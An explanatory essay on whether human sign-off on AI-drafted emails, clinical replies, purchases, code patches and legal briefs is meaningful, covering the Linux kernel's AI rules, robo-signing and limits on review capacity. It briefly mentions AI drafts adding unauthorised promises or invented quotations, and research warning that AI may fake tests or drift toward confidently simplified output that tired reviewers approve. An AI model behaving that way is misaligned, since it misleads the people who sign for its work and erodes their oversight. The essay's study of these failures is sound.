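# Approving AI output in one's own name, and whether the approval is meaningful

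## What people approve when AI writes, buys or performs for them

A person signs off on AI output, or approves it, when they accept it so that it goes out or stands in their name. That person is the signer. Office workers sign off when they send an email that a mail app drafted, lawyers when they file a brief with machine-written paragraphs, and shoppers when they confirm a basket that a software agent filled. The act is usually small, often one tap on a button, yet employers, courts and recipients rely on it. Whether such an approval is "meaningful" is a question for human-factors research, contract and agency law, and the sociology of speech. Much of the disagreement arises because people expect different things from the same approval.

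### Four cases

A customer emails a furniture shop to complain that a sofa arrived three weeks late. The manager presses a button on a phone to generate a reply, sees a courteous apology and sends it without noticing that the fourth sentence promises a full refund. Shop policy allows only a partial credit for late delivery. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports the same design in Gmail, Outlook and Superhuman. The user can type an instruction, views the generated reply in a pop-up window and accepts it with a button. The pop-up covers the incoming email, so the user has to judge the reply from memory of that email.

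In the second case, a patient asks through a hospital's messaging portal whether a test result means she should stop taking a medicine. Software drafts an answer before the doctor opens the message. The doctor reads the draft, perhaps changes a line, and sends it under their own name. Hospitals already do this at scale. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, reported that its drafting tool had helped staff write over 55,000 messages to patients.

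The third case comes from AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents. A shopper asks for red shoes, but the agent puts a blue pair in the basket and the shopper approves it. Version 0.1 of the standard recorded that approval in a mandate, a digital record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The mandate lists the exact goods, the price and the destination, and the shopper signs it with a key stored on their own device. If the shopper later disputes the charge, the merchant can produce the mandate to show that the shopper approved the blue pair.

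Last, a chief executive or an actor approves the release of a recording made with a clone of their voice. The clone is a digital replica, which means a computer-made voice or likeness of a real, identifiable person. The person approving the recording never spoke the sentences in it. They may have read the script closely, or played only the first twenty seconds and said it sounded fine.

### Four jobs for one approval

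People use approvals for at least four purposes. One is to catch errors, such as a wrong dose or colour, before they do harm. Another is to give consent, which means that the signer understands and agrees to what will be done in their name. An approval may also have to establish who is responsible, so that the customer or patient knows whom to turn to when something goes wrong. And it may have to show that the work is the signer's own, meaning that the words or the performance came from them in some sense that matters to the recipient.

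Signatures on paper had several uses too. According to a United Nations guide to its model law on electronic commerce, a signature might show that someone intended to be bound by a contract, to endorse authorship of a text, or to associate themselves with a document someone else wrote. So lawyers were already separating "I wrote this" from "I adopt this" well before people used AI to write. The guide then reduces a signature to two basic functions: identifying a document's author and confirming that the author approved its content. It doesn't list catching errors as a use, and neither basic function depends on how closely the signer read the document.

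The refund email shows that an approval can do one of these jobs without doing the others. The manager's tap does the third job well. Under the general principle in the United Nations guide, the originator of an electronic message is bound by it if they effectively sent it. The guide adds that this rule attributes messages and does not assign responsibility, and a court might still ask whether the manager had the power to promise refunds. But the customer doesn't need to find out who or what wrote the sentence. They have a promise from the shop's manager, and the shop must either keep it or explain why it need not.

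The same tap fails at the other three jobs. It didn't stop the mistaken promise from going out. The manager agreed to send an apology without knowing that money was involved, so they didn't consent to the refund in any ordinary sense. The email wasn't the manager's own either, since they neither wrote it nor decided to offer a refund.

Other combinations are possible. A manager who notices the refund, knows the policy and decides that this customer deserves an exception has fully consented to the letter but has not written it. Another manager, who reads every line but misremembers the policy, knowingly agrees to the refund and misses the error. The most important job of approval also differs between cases. The patient mostly needs someone to catch bad advice. The shopper's complaint is about consent, because the shopper never wanted the blue shoes, even though they may be good shoes. Consent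 also matters for the cloned voice, but so does the fourth job, because listeners may assume that the executive actually said these things.

The email case is invented, but Zindulka and colleagues ran an experiment on how people send such replies. They had 126 people each answer nine prepared emails on their own phones, three without AI, three with full reply generation and three with a design that mixed sentence suggestions with AI revision. The researchers gave participants a short briefing on what each answer should convey, for example that they were unavailable on the date of a school reunion, but did not give it to the language model. With full reply generation, participants sent 77.8% of emails without editing the draft.

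That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because in 82% of the full-generation emails people had typed an instruction straight away, and so had already put something of their own into the reply. But for 83 emails, across both AI designs, people supplied nothing and let the model work from the incoming message alone. Of these, 49% missed a key point of the briefing, compared with 13% of the emails people wrote by hand. The researchers thought most of the replies that missed a key point would still have been believable. Participants also rated their control over the content lower with either AI design than when typing for themselves. They were paid volunteers answering fictional emails, so the rates may not be the same for real ones. Still, real replies can probably also be polished and plausible while containing nothing that only the signer knew.

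### Before the act, after it, and in bulk

Item approval means approving one message, purchase, command or recording at a time, as the signers do in all four cases. Standing authority is permission given in advance for any act within stated limits. The current version of the payment standard, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, allows both. In its "direct" mode, the user sees the exact checkout and approves it. In its "autonomous" mode, the user signs a set of constraints, and the agent later uses its own key to complete a purchase that meets them. In both modes, the consent screen must run on deterministic code, with no language model between the user and what they are signing.

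A typical standing instruction, from the earlier version of AP2, is to buy a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Standing authority can also lead to item approval. In another example from that version, a user authorises an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000, but the merchant finds three kinds of seat that qualify and asks the user to choose.

Both forms are kinds of authorisation, which is permission given before an act is done. Ratification, a term from agency law (the rules for people who act on behalf of others), comes afterwards. It means adopting an act that someone did on one's behalf without authority, so that the act binds as if one had authorised it. The person being acted for is called the principal. In the refund case, the shop is the principal and the manager acts for it. If the manager had no authority to promise refunds, but the owner finds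 out and pays this one anyway, the owner has ratified the promise. This holds only if the owner knew enough about what they were adopting, a condition that a good deal of law addresses.

### Who utters, who composes, who commits

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in the essay "Footing" in *Forms of Talk*, divided the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles that fit these cases well. The "animator" utters the words, and Goffman described this role as a sounding box or talking machine. The "author" selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The third role belongs to the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, so the single word "speaker" usually causes no confusion. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, illustrate the split with a press secretary who utters a statement,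 a speechwriter who composed it, and a head of state who is socially responsible for it.

Goffman called the third role the "principal" and said he meant it in the legalistic sense, but the overlap with agency law is awkward. When the manager writes "we will refund you", the manager takes a position, while the shop is the principal in the lawyer's sense. It is clearer to keep "principal" for agency law and call Goffman's third role "the one who commits". Goffman noted that people often commit themselves as holders of an office or members of a group, as the manager does with "we", and so speak for more than themselves.

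In these terms, someone who signs off on an AI draft commits to a text they did not compose. This describes both the email and the doctor's reply. It fits the shoes less well, since a shopping basket isn't really an utterance, though the signed mandate is close to one. The cloned voice goes a step further than the Goodwins' example. A politician with a speechwriter hands over the composing but still has to deliver the words, or send a press secretary who is visibly someone else. With a digital replica, software also does the speaking, in a voice that listeners recognise as the executive's. Of the three roles, the executive keeps only the commitment, which comes solely from the approval.

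### What AI changes

People separated these roles long before AI. Secretaries drafted letters for their employers to sign, and ghostwriters wrote memoirs for celebrities. Goffman remarked that interpreters often translate speeches that someone else wrote for the speaker. Researchers have kept the old vocabulary. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) takes its name from users who do not feel that AI-generated text is theirs but declare themselves its authors anyway. AI has changed the volume of drafts, their fluency, and the standing of whatever does the drafting.

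Software can draft a reply to every message, whereas a secretary drafts only the letters that somebody has decided to send. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a large New York health system where AI drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. The 75 professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts, and the unused ones added to what they had to review. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, live pilots elsewhere also found low use of the drafts and a nearly universal need for clinicians to edit them before sending.

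This low rate of use contrasts with the email experiment, where participants sent most generated replies unchanged. Clinicians know things about the patient that the draft lacks, and they could lose their professional licence, whereas the experiment's participants had nothing at stake. Still, a low rate of use is weak evidence of how carefully doctors read the drafts they send. Time savings are no better a guide. Memorial Hermann reported an average saving of nine seconds per comment on a test result, but most clinicians could still be reading properly while a few have stopped.

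Fluency matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgement. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it with software that advises doctors, according to the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review raises the concern that generative models make the bias worse, since assured prose can convey more confidence than its content deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. There is some reason to expect it, though. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note that AI assistants sometimes hedge or decline, but that an answer's tone doesn't reliably show whether anything supports it. Readers who have learned to treat clumsy writing as a warning sign therefore get no such warning when an unsupported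 answer is fluent.

Volume and fluency also make each other's effects worse. Chaturvedi and colleagues report repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent enough, though most independent evaluations of human oversight have used simulated conditions. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add the more basic difficulty that organisations often buy systems because they are supposed to outperform people, then ask people to monitor them.

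Chaturvedi and colleagues take their idea of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treated it as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can question and judge them, and may then face consequences. A secretary who slipped an unauthorised refund into a letter could face all of this, including losing the job. A language model can generate an explanation on request, but it has no job, savings or licence to lose. AP2's principles for disputes reflect this. Accountability should nearly always "land on a real-world entity", meaning the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and should reach the AI agent only where the transaction rested on a decision by the agent that proves wrong. Even then, some company behind the agent would presumably have to pay.

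When no accountable drafter shares the blame, more of it falls on the signer, sometimes unfairly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recall that Boeing at first blamed the pilots for the two 737 Max crashes, before investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system and training materials that gave pilots too little information about it. The stakes of a refund email are much lower, but the situation is similar. The mail app's developer chose to cover the incoming message with a pop-up, and the shop chose to switch the feature on, but the customer will complain to the manager first because the manager's name is at the bottom of the email.

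## The view that a signature is enough because it settles who answers

On this view, the main purpose of a signature is to name one person who answers for the result, as the manager's name does on the refund email. How they did the work and how closely they checked it is their own business until something goes wrong.

One argument for the view is that outsiders usually can't see how someone did the work, so a rule about methods binds only the people honest enough to admit what they did. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, argued along these lines in January 2026, when a colleague wanted the project's documentation to address "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written code. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), he replied that documentation would never fix the problem, because people who send slop don't label it.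 A rule about who answers applies to the named person whatever tools they used. A single name also makes it harder for two people to each assume that the other checked.

The signer may also be the best judge of how much checking is worth doing. Suppose that reading a drafted reply carefully takes £1 worth of the manager's time, and that one draft in a hundred contains a mistake that careful reading would catch. If such a mistake costs the shop £50, reading saves an average of 50p per draft, which is less than the time is worth. If it costs £400, reading saves an average of £4 and is worth doing. The manager can estimate these figures, but someone writing a general rule for all business email cannot. Legal scholars who follow Guido Calabresi call the person who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and argue that the law should generally make that person bear the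 loss.

Signers have reason to weigh the time they save against the full risk of a mistake only if they bear the loss. When a doctor skims a drafted reply, the doctor saves time but the patient runs most of the risk. The view therefore depends on responsibility having real consequences for the signer, and whether those consequences make people check is a separate, empirical question.

### The Linux kernel's rule

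The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, have put much of this view in writing. Anyone may send them a patch, or proposed code change, and maintainers decide whether to accept it. Every patch needs a line beginning "Signed-off-by", followed by a person's name. With version 7.0, released earlier in 2026, the developers added a rule for machine-written code to the kernel's documentation, under the title *AI Coding Assistants*.

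Its central clause forbids AI agents from adding the sign-off line, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The certificate is a short text from 2004, when the software company SCO was suing IBM over code in Linux. The signer certifies one of three things: that they created all or part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that they based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from someone who had certified one of these three things and haven't changed it. The signer also accepts that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and their name.

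The certificate therefore covers legal rights in the code, not whether the code works or whether the signer has read it. In *What about trust?*, the kernel developer Laurent Pinchart (2025) corrected a reader who believed that the line implied "both authorship and responsibility". He pointed out that signers certify that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on.

The AI rule makes up for this with four duties for the human submitter:

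- to review all the AI-generated code
- to ensure that it complies with the licensing requirements
- to add their own sign-off
- to take full responsibility for the contribution

The duty to review is the main addition, since the certificate alone would let someone sign code they had never opened. The licensing duty may be the hardest to carry out, because a model can reproduce code from its training data and the submitter may have no practical way to recognise it.

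"Full responsibility" mostly means having to answer questions. The companion Linux kernel document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Those who can't should not submit it, and if they do, maintainers may reject the patches without detailed review. A maintainer can test a contributor's understanding by asking why the code does what it does, without knowing anything about the tools used. So the kernel's version of the view requires the person who signs the work to be able to explain it.

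Other projects don't accept that having a responsible human is enough. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) contrasts Linux with Gentoo, which banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethical concerns, and with NetBSD, whose core developers must approve such code in writing before it is added.

### The dispute over the "Assisted-by" tag

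Under the original rule, patches made with AI help were also supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag giving the tool and the exact model version. This clause fits the view badly because it let readers see how the contributor had done the work.

On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) complained on the project's mailing list that the tag had turned the kernel's history into free advertising for AI companies. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, replied that, as he remembered, the tag was meant to help developers find possibly affected code if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright or if a model proved prone to certain security flaws.

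The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, partly because not everyone followed it. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was true of every kernel rule. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, also wanted to keep the tag and said it was already useful for many patches in his areas. Another developer thought it would be more useful to know how much people had relied on a model, and suggested a scale from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

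Brauner preferred to let the maintainers of each part of the kernel set their own rules. He pointed to a policy he had brought to systemd, another Linux project, which Carlos Maiolino (2026) called very reasonable. Contributors there must "fully own" their work and do the thinking before they use a tool, and they can be excluded if they can't show they understand the code. Nobody may credit an AI tool as an author, a position many scientific journals share. Pinchart, who saw little value in the tag, still wanted submitters to disclose their use of AI somewhere outside the permanent record.

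On 22 July Corbet circulated a compromise, written by Brauner, that cut the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". He was nervous about applying it without a consensus, and noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. The shorter tag reached the Linux kernel documentation, but at a summit in Prague on 8 October, about 30 senior developers agreed to drop it. Linux Stans reports that the tag appeared on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, or about 10%, while one maintainer at the summit guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Kroah-Hartman had by then changed sides. When Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers too, and said he expects contributors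 to understand what they are doing.

The current Linux kernel documentation has no section on the tag. It keeps the ban on AI sign-offs and the four duties word for word, and its bug-fixing procedure requires an AI assistant to leave its results for the human to review and never send anything itself. The October proposal left the companion guidelines unchanged, and those still call for contributors to describe their tools, and sometimes their prompts, in the notes that accompany a patch. Some reports made the change sound bigger than it was, such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), whose headline is true only of the tag.

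This only partly supports the view that others need not inspect how someone did the work. The developers gave up on the tag mainly because so few people used it. Many of them still want to know about AI use, since reviewers have to decide where to spend their limited time. Linux Stans reports that when one maintainer half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, another said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

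That same month, Torvalds submitted a set of patches of his own. According to Slashdot, Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events. Few signers, if any, know the kernel better or have more reputation at stake, yet Torvalds missed the bug. The kernel can trust signatures partly because other people read the code afterwards.

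### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Courts also rely on signatures, but they define more closely what the signer must have done. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer must sign every paper filed in a federal civil case, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. Anyone who presents such a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that to the best of their knowledge:

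- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay
- its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation
- its denials of the other side's facts are warranted on the evidence

The signer need not have written any of the brief. A judge doesn't normally ask how it was produced, and a junior colleague, a template or a language model could have drafted it. In this respect Rule 11 matches the view well. The Supreme Court went further in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), holding that courts could impose penalties under the rule only on the lawyer who signed, not on the law firm. Justice Scalia wrote that the signature was meant to bring home to the signer a personal responsibility that they could not delegate. A 1993 amendment partly reversed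 this by making firms jointly responsible except in unusual circumstances. The signature still identifies someone who must answer, but it no longer protects their firm from penalties.

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a July 2026 decision that Eugene Volokh (2026) quoted at length in *Reason*, the California Court of Appeal had to decide how much of the checking a lawyer may delegate. The lawyer had used AI to add passages to a brief during breaks in another trial, and the brief contained invented quotations on points that mattered. He had asked his paralegal to verify the additions, but after a short exchange she believed that he had already checked them.

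The court held that the plan would have been wrong even if the paralegal had done her part. The State Bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output before it goes to court, and the court held that this lawyer had to personally review the main authorities his argument relied on. It ordered him to pay $1,500. The court applied California's professional duties, not Rule 11, so the decision doesn't bind federal judges.

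The case supports the claim that a signature settles who answers, but counts against the claim that this is enough. Having a single responsible name should prevent this kind of mix-up, and the court had no trouble deciding who had to answer. But it didn't let the signer decide how much checking was enough. It set a minimum and specified who had to do it, because false citations waste the time of the opposing lawyers and the court, who had no say in the lawyer's decision to save his own time by skipping the check.

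In September 2026 a judge of the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals in workplace disputes, warned that people representing themselves have the same duty to check. Rule 11 in the United States covers them too. The argument that the signer is best placed to check is weaker here, because a dismissed employee with a chatbot may have no legal training. They can at least find out whether a case exists, since Britain's National Archives publishes many judgments online for free. Judging whether the case supports the argument is much harder, and Rule 11 allows for that difference because its standard is reasonableness "under the circumstances".

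### The hand and the decision

A 2005 opinion from the US Justice Department shows a limit to what a signature can do. The US Constitution requires the President to sign any bill he approves, but Howard Nielson, of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised the White House that he need not do so with his own hand. Under a long-standing legal principle, a person can sign a document by directing someone else to put their name on it, so the President may tell a subordinate to affix his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces it. Barack Obama did this in 2011, when he was in France and Congress had just extended parts of the Patriot Act. But Nielson stressed that the President had to make the decision to approve and sign the bill himself.

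This helps explain the kernel's ban on AI sign-offs. Git, the program kernel developers use to record changes, adds the sign-off line automatically if the developer types a short option, so the developers evidently don't mind a machine typing it. But an AI agent running Git by itself could add an identical line without anyone having decided to sign off.

The refund email has the opposite problem, because the manager personally pressed the button but never decided to give a refund. A defender of the view would say that the manager decided to send the email, and that this is enough to make them answer for it. The opinion doesn't settle the point. Presidents sign thousand-page bills on the advice of their staff, and Nielson didn't suggest that they must read them first.

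### Could the signer have refused?

The main objection to this view is that an organisation can make someone responsible for harm they had no real chance to prevent. An employee who must approve 400 drafted letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and the manager who set that quota may have been better placed to prevent a mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

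Defenders of the view reply that the signer could always have refused to sign. The kernel's guidelines tell contributors to refuse when they can't defend a patch, and the health professionals in the New York study described earlier left most AI drafts unused. They can realistically refuse, since a doctor can type a reply instead and a contributor loses only a patch. The employee with 400 letters might lose their job for refusing, and refusing doesn't protect the recipients if someone else will sign instead.

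People also need a reason to refuse, and a fluent draft may not give them one. Defenders of the view have a better answer here, because signers usually know whether they have checked. The California lawyer could know that he hadn't read the cases without suspecting the quotations. This answer fails for faults that a careful check would have missed, such as code that a model copied from an unknown source. Rule 11 allows for such faults by requiring only a reasonable inquiry. The kernel's duty of full responsibility does not, although a contributor who falls short of it risks losing the maintainers' trust, not being fined or losing a professional licence.

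## The view that most approval is nominal

An approval is nominal if the person who records it could not have changed the output, or in practice did not examine it. On this view, most approvals of AI output are nominal. Its proponents argue that people cannot reliably do the checking that approval implies, and that AI output grows faster than the time people have to review it. They add that when someone approves the output anyway, the record protects the organisation or the software vendor and leaves the signer open to blame.

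### Robo-signing

The employee who must approve 400 letters a day had a real counterpart before AI. Jeffrey Stephan ran a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage, an American home-loan company, that prepared documents for foreclosures, in which a lender takes the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. Many of these documents were affidavits, which are written statements that the signer swears are true. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day.

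The affidavit at issue concerned Nicole Bradbury, a borrower in Maine. In it, Stephan swore that he had custody and control of the loan records and that a true copy of her loan note was attached. He testified that he usually checked the borrower's name, the sums and dates, and his own authority to sign. He didn't read every paragraph or look at the attachments, and he agreed that he didn't know whether the rest was true. A notary then certified the affidavit, although Stephan had not appeared before one. He knew that judges relied on these affidavits, and he believed he was following company policy.

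Stephan estimated that an affidavit of this kind took him five to ten minutes. He can't have spent that long on every document, since 400 of them at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours. Deeds and other papers may have gone faster, but even 100 affidavits at five minutes each would fill a working day.

He was not unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes the practice of having a few people sign large numbers of such documents, and also mentions testimony from employees of J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes Beth Ann Cottrell, a Chase employee who had no personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

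After Stephan's testimony came out, GMAC's parent company, by then called Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. The article overstates the case when it says he never read the paperwork, since he testified that he checked the figures every time. National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer* reported that Connecticut's attorney general began an investigation and spoke of a potential fraud on the court. In 2012 Ally and four other large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

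*GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, in National Mortgage Professional, reports that GMAC called the problem a "procedural error" and said it believed the contents of the affidavits were accurate. If they were, the missing checks may have harmed few borrowers. But GMAC could make that statement only after an internal review, in which it had to do some of the checking that Stephan's signature was supposed to show he had already done.

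### Can people do the checking?

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, published a survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. He compared what the policies expect of overseers with research on what people manage to do, and concluded that people can't do what the policies ask. The survey doesn't measure how often overseers under those policies fail, but it shows how widely governments assume that oversight works. Governments still make that assumption. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

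Language models may produce output that is harder to check than that of older software. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about policing. An older tool might give an officer a risk score, which the officer would weigh against information the tool didn't have. A language model that summarises a case file does analysis the officer would otherwise do. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must either already know the right analysis or go back to the file and produce it, which uses up the time the software was meant to save.

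This problem is serious for long summaries but smaller for many other outputs. A shop manager who knows the refund policy can check a promised refund in seconds, and a lawyer can look up a citation much faster than they can write a brief.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people also get worse at checking the more they do it: "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, add to this problem by repeatedly asking for permission. Users develop approval fatigue, paying less attention as they approve many items in a row. They also lose track of what the agent has done so far, which they need to know to judge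 the next request.

Approvals from tired users could also make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because the summary sounds confident. Training on that approval would make the model more likely to produce confident, simplified summaries, which later users would find even easier to approve without thinking.

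Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and haven't shown that it happens. They argue from earlier research, some of it thin, such as developers' own accounts of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. These are good reasons to expect people to adapt slowly, but not to conclude that they won't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, staff rotation and better-designed requests for approval, so they are criticising how companies now build and use agents rather than approval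 itself.

### More drafts than minutes

Even an alert and skilled signer needs time. Someone with an hour to approve 200 drafts has 18 seconds for each. If a proper reading takes 90 seconds, the signer can either read 40 drafts properly and approve the other 160 without doing so, or rush through all 200.

Naito (2026) turns this into a general condition in *Flow-by-Flow*, V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time needed to review one to the required depth, and C is the total time reviewers have. If V × L stays above C for long, review becomes nominal however hard the reviewers try.

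Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito assumes that each year the load, V × L, grows by a steady percentage, while an organisation can add only a roughly constant amount of review time, so the load eventually overtakes capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers is otherwise fixed, doubling that number delays this point by ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Reviewers can keep up indefinitely only if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the load.

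More accurate AI may not solve the problem either. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves 2% of them, or 20. AI then helps companies submit three times as many applications, while better screening halves the regulator's error rate. The regulator now wrongly approves 1% of 3,000 applications, or 30, so harmful approvals have risen by half even though each decision is more reliable.

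The tripling and halving come from Naito, who argues that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters in high-risk fields. That is reasonable for a medicines regulator, but the example leaves out the benefits. Some of the 2,000 extra applications may be for useful medicines that patients would not otherwise have had.

Naito limits the model to fields that meet four conditions:

- mistakes can cause severe or irreversible harm
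- no mechanical test can establish whether an output is correct
- a human reviewer or the organisation using the output must answer for errors
- anyone may submit material, so the volume can grow faster than the time to review it

Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet all four conditions, but most everyday approvals don't. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the number of cases depends on a caseload the hospital controls, and much the same may be true of replies drafted for a doctor. Software can check whether a basket of shoes costs less than $100. A mistaken refund isn't severe or irreversible. The signer with 200 drafts still has only 18 seconds for each, but the prediction that things must get worse doesn't automatically apply to that signer.

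Naito also describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, though some evidence supports its parts. When US patent examiners are promoted and have fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. The number of applications can also jump suddenly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

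In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the argument about volume to companies that use AI to write their own research code. They conclude that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They expect the amount of output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work too advanced for people to understand, which researchers have worried about for years. People who don't know what the AI has done are less likely to notice that it faked a test or misunderstood the request.

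Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% from early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Humans still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the earlier rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes that showed AI use.

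Since the typical contributor's output nearly tripled, reviewers may have written at least as many comments in total as before. If so, they were spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code, as Naito's model predicts, and hadn't simply become careless. But comments are only a rough sign of understanding, and routine code may need fewer of them.

People who approve code they don't understand can't be relied on to catch its errors, and they don't know what risks they are accepting. But their colleagues still know whose name is on it, so "meaningless" is also too strong a word if it covers every purpose of an approval.

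### Who benefits from the record

Green argued that oversight rules can cause harm, as well as fail to prevent it, by making faulty or controversial systems look legitimate. For example, a welfare agency might want to use software to score families for risk, even though critics say the scores are unreliable. If a caseworker must approve every decision, the agency can point to the caseworker and keep using the software without fixing it. In Green's account, the rule creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm. This claim is harder to test than the one about people's abilities, since an agency might have bought the same software without such a rule.

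If the agency and the vendor avoid the blame, it may fall on the person who approved the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the automated system and the people who built or ran it. The approver can end up in this role by accident or by design.

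One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level. The operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, decided there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had given them misleading information and that managers had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks.

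She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

These people were operating machines rather than approving drafts, so the cases show only that blame can fall on whoever is nearest. Robo-signing is closer to approval but only partly supports the claim. Stephan became known as "the robo-signer", although his employer had set up the process he followed. However, his signatures protected the company only until a lawyer questioned him about them, and the company then had to halt evictions and pay to settle.

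### What a light check can still do

One reply to the capacity argument is that the average of 18 seconds is misleading, because sensible people don't give every draft the same attention. Suppose 180 of the 200 drafts only confirm that a message has arrived, and take five seconds each to review. Those take 15 minutes in total, which leaves 45 minutes for the other 20, or two and a quarter minutes each.

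This works only if the signer can tell which drafts matter. Relins and Birks doubt that organisations can sort uses of AI this way in advance. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether someone vulnerable needs protection. The refund email was similarly hard to sort because it looked like an ordinary apology. Sorting is easier when the risky part is easy to spot. A mail app, for example, could flag every draft that offers money. Experiments can test whether people do check most carefully where the stakes are highest.

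A low rejection rate doesn't prove that approval is nominal either. If nearly all the drafts are good, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them. An organisation can check whether approval is nominal by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real items and counting how many the reviewer stops. Naito recommends this, as do Mitchell and colleagues. Without such tests across many workplaces, the claim that most approvals are nominal remains a guess, even if the reasons behind it are sound.

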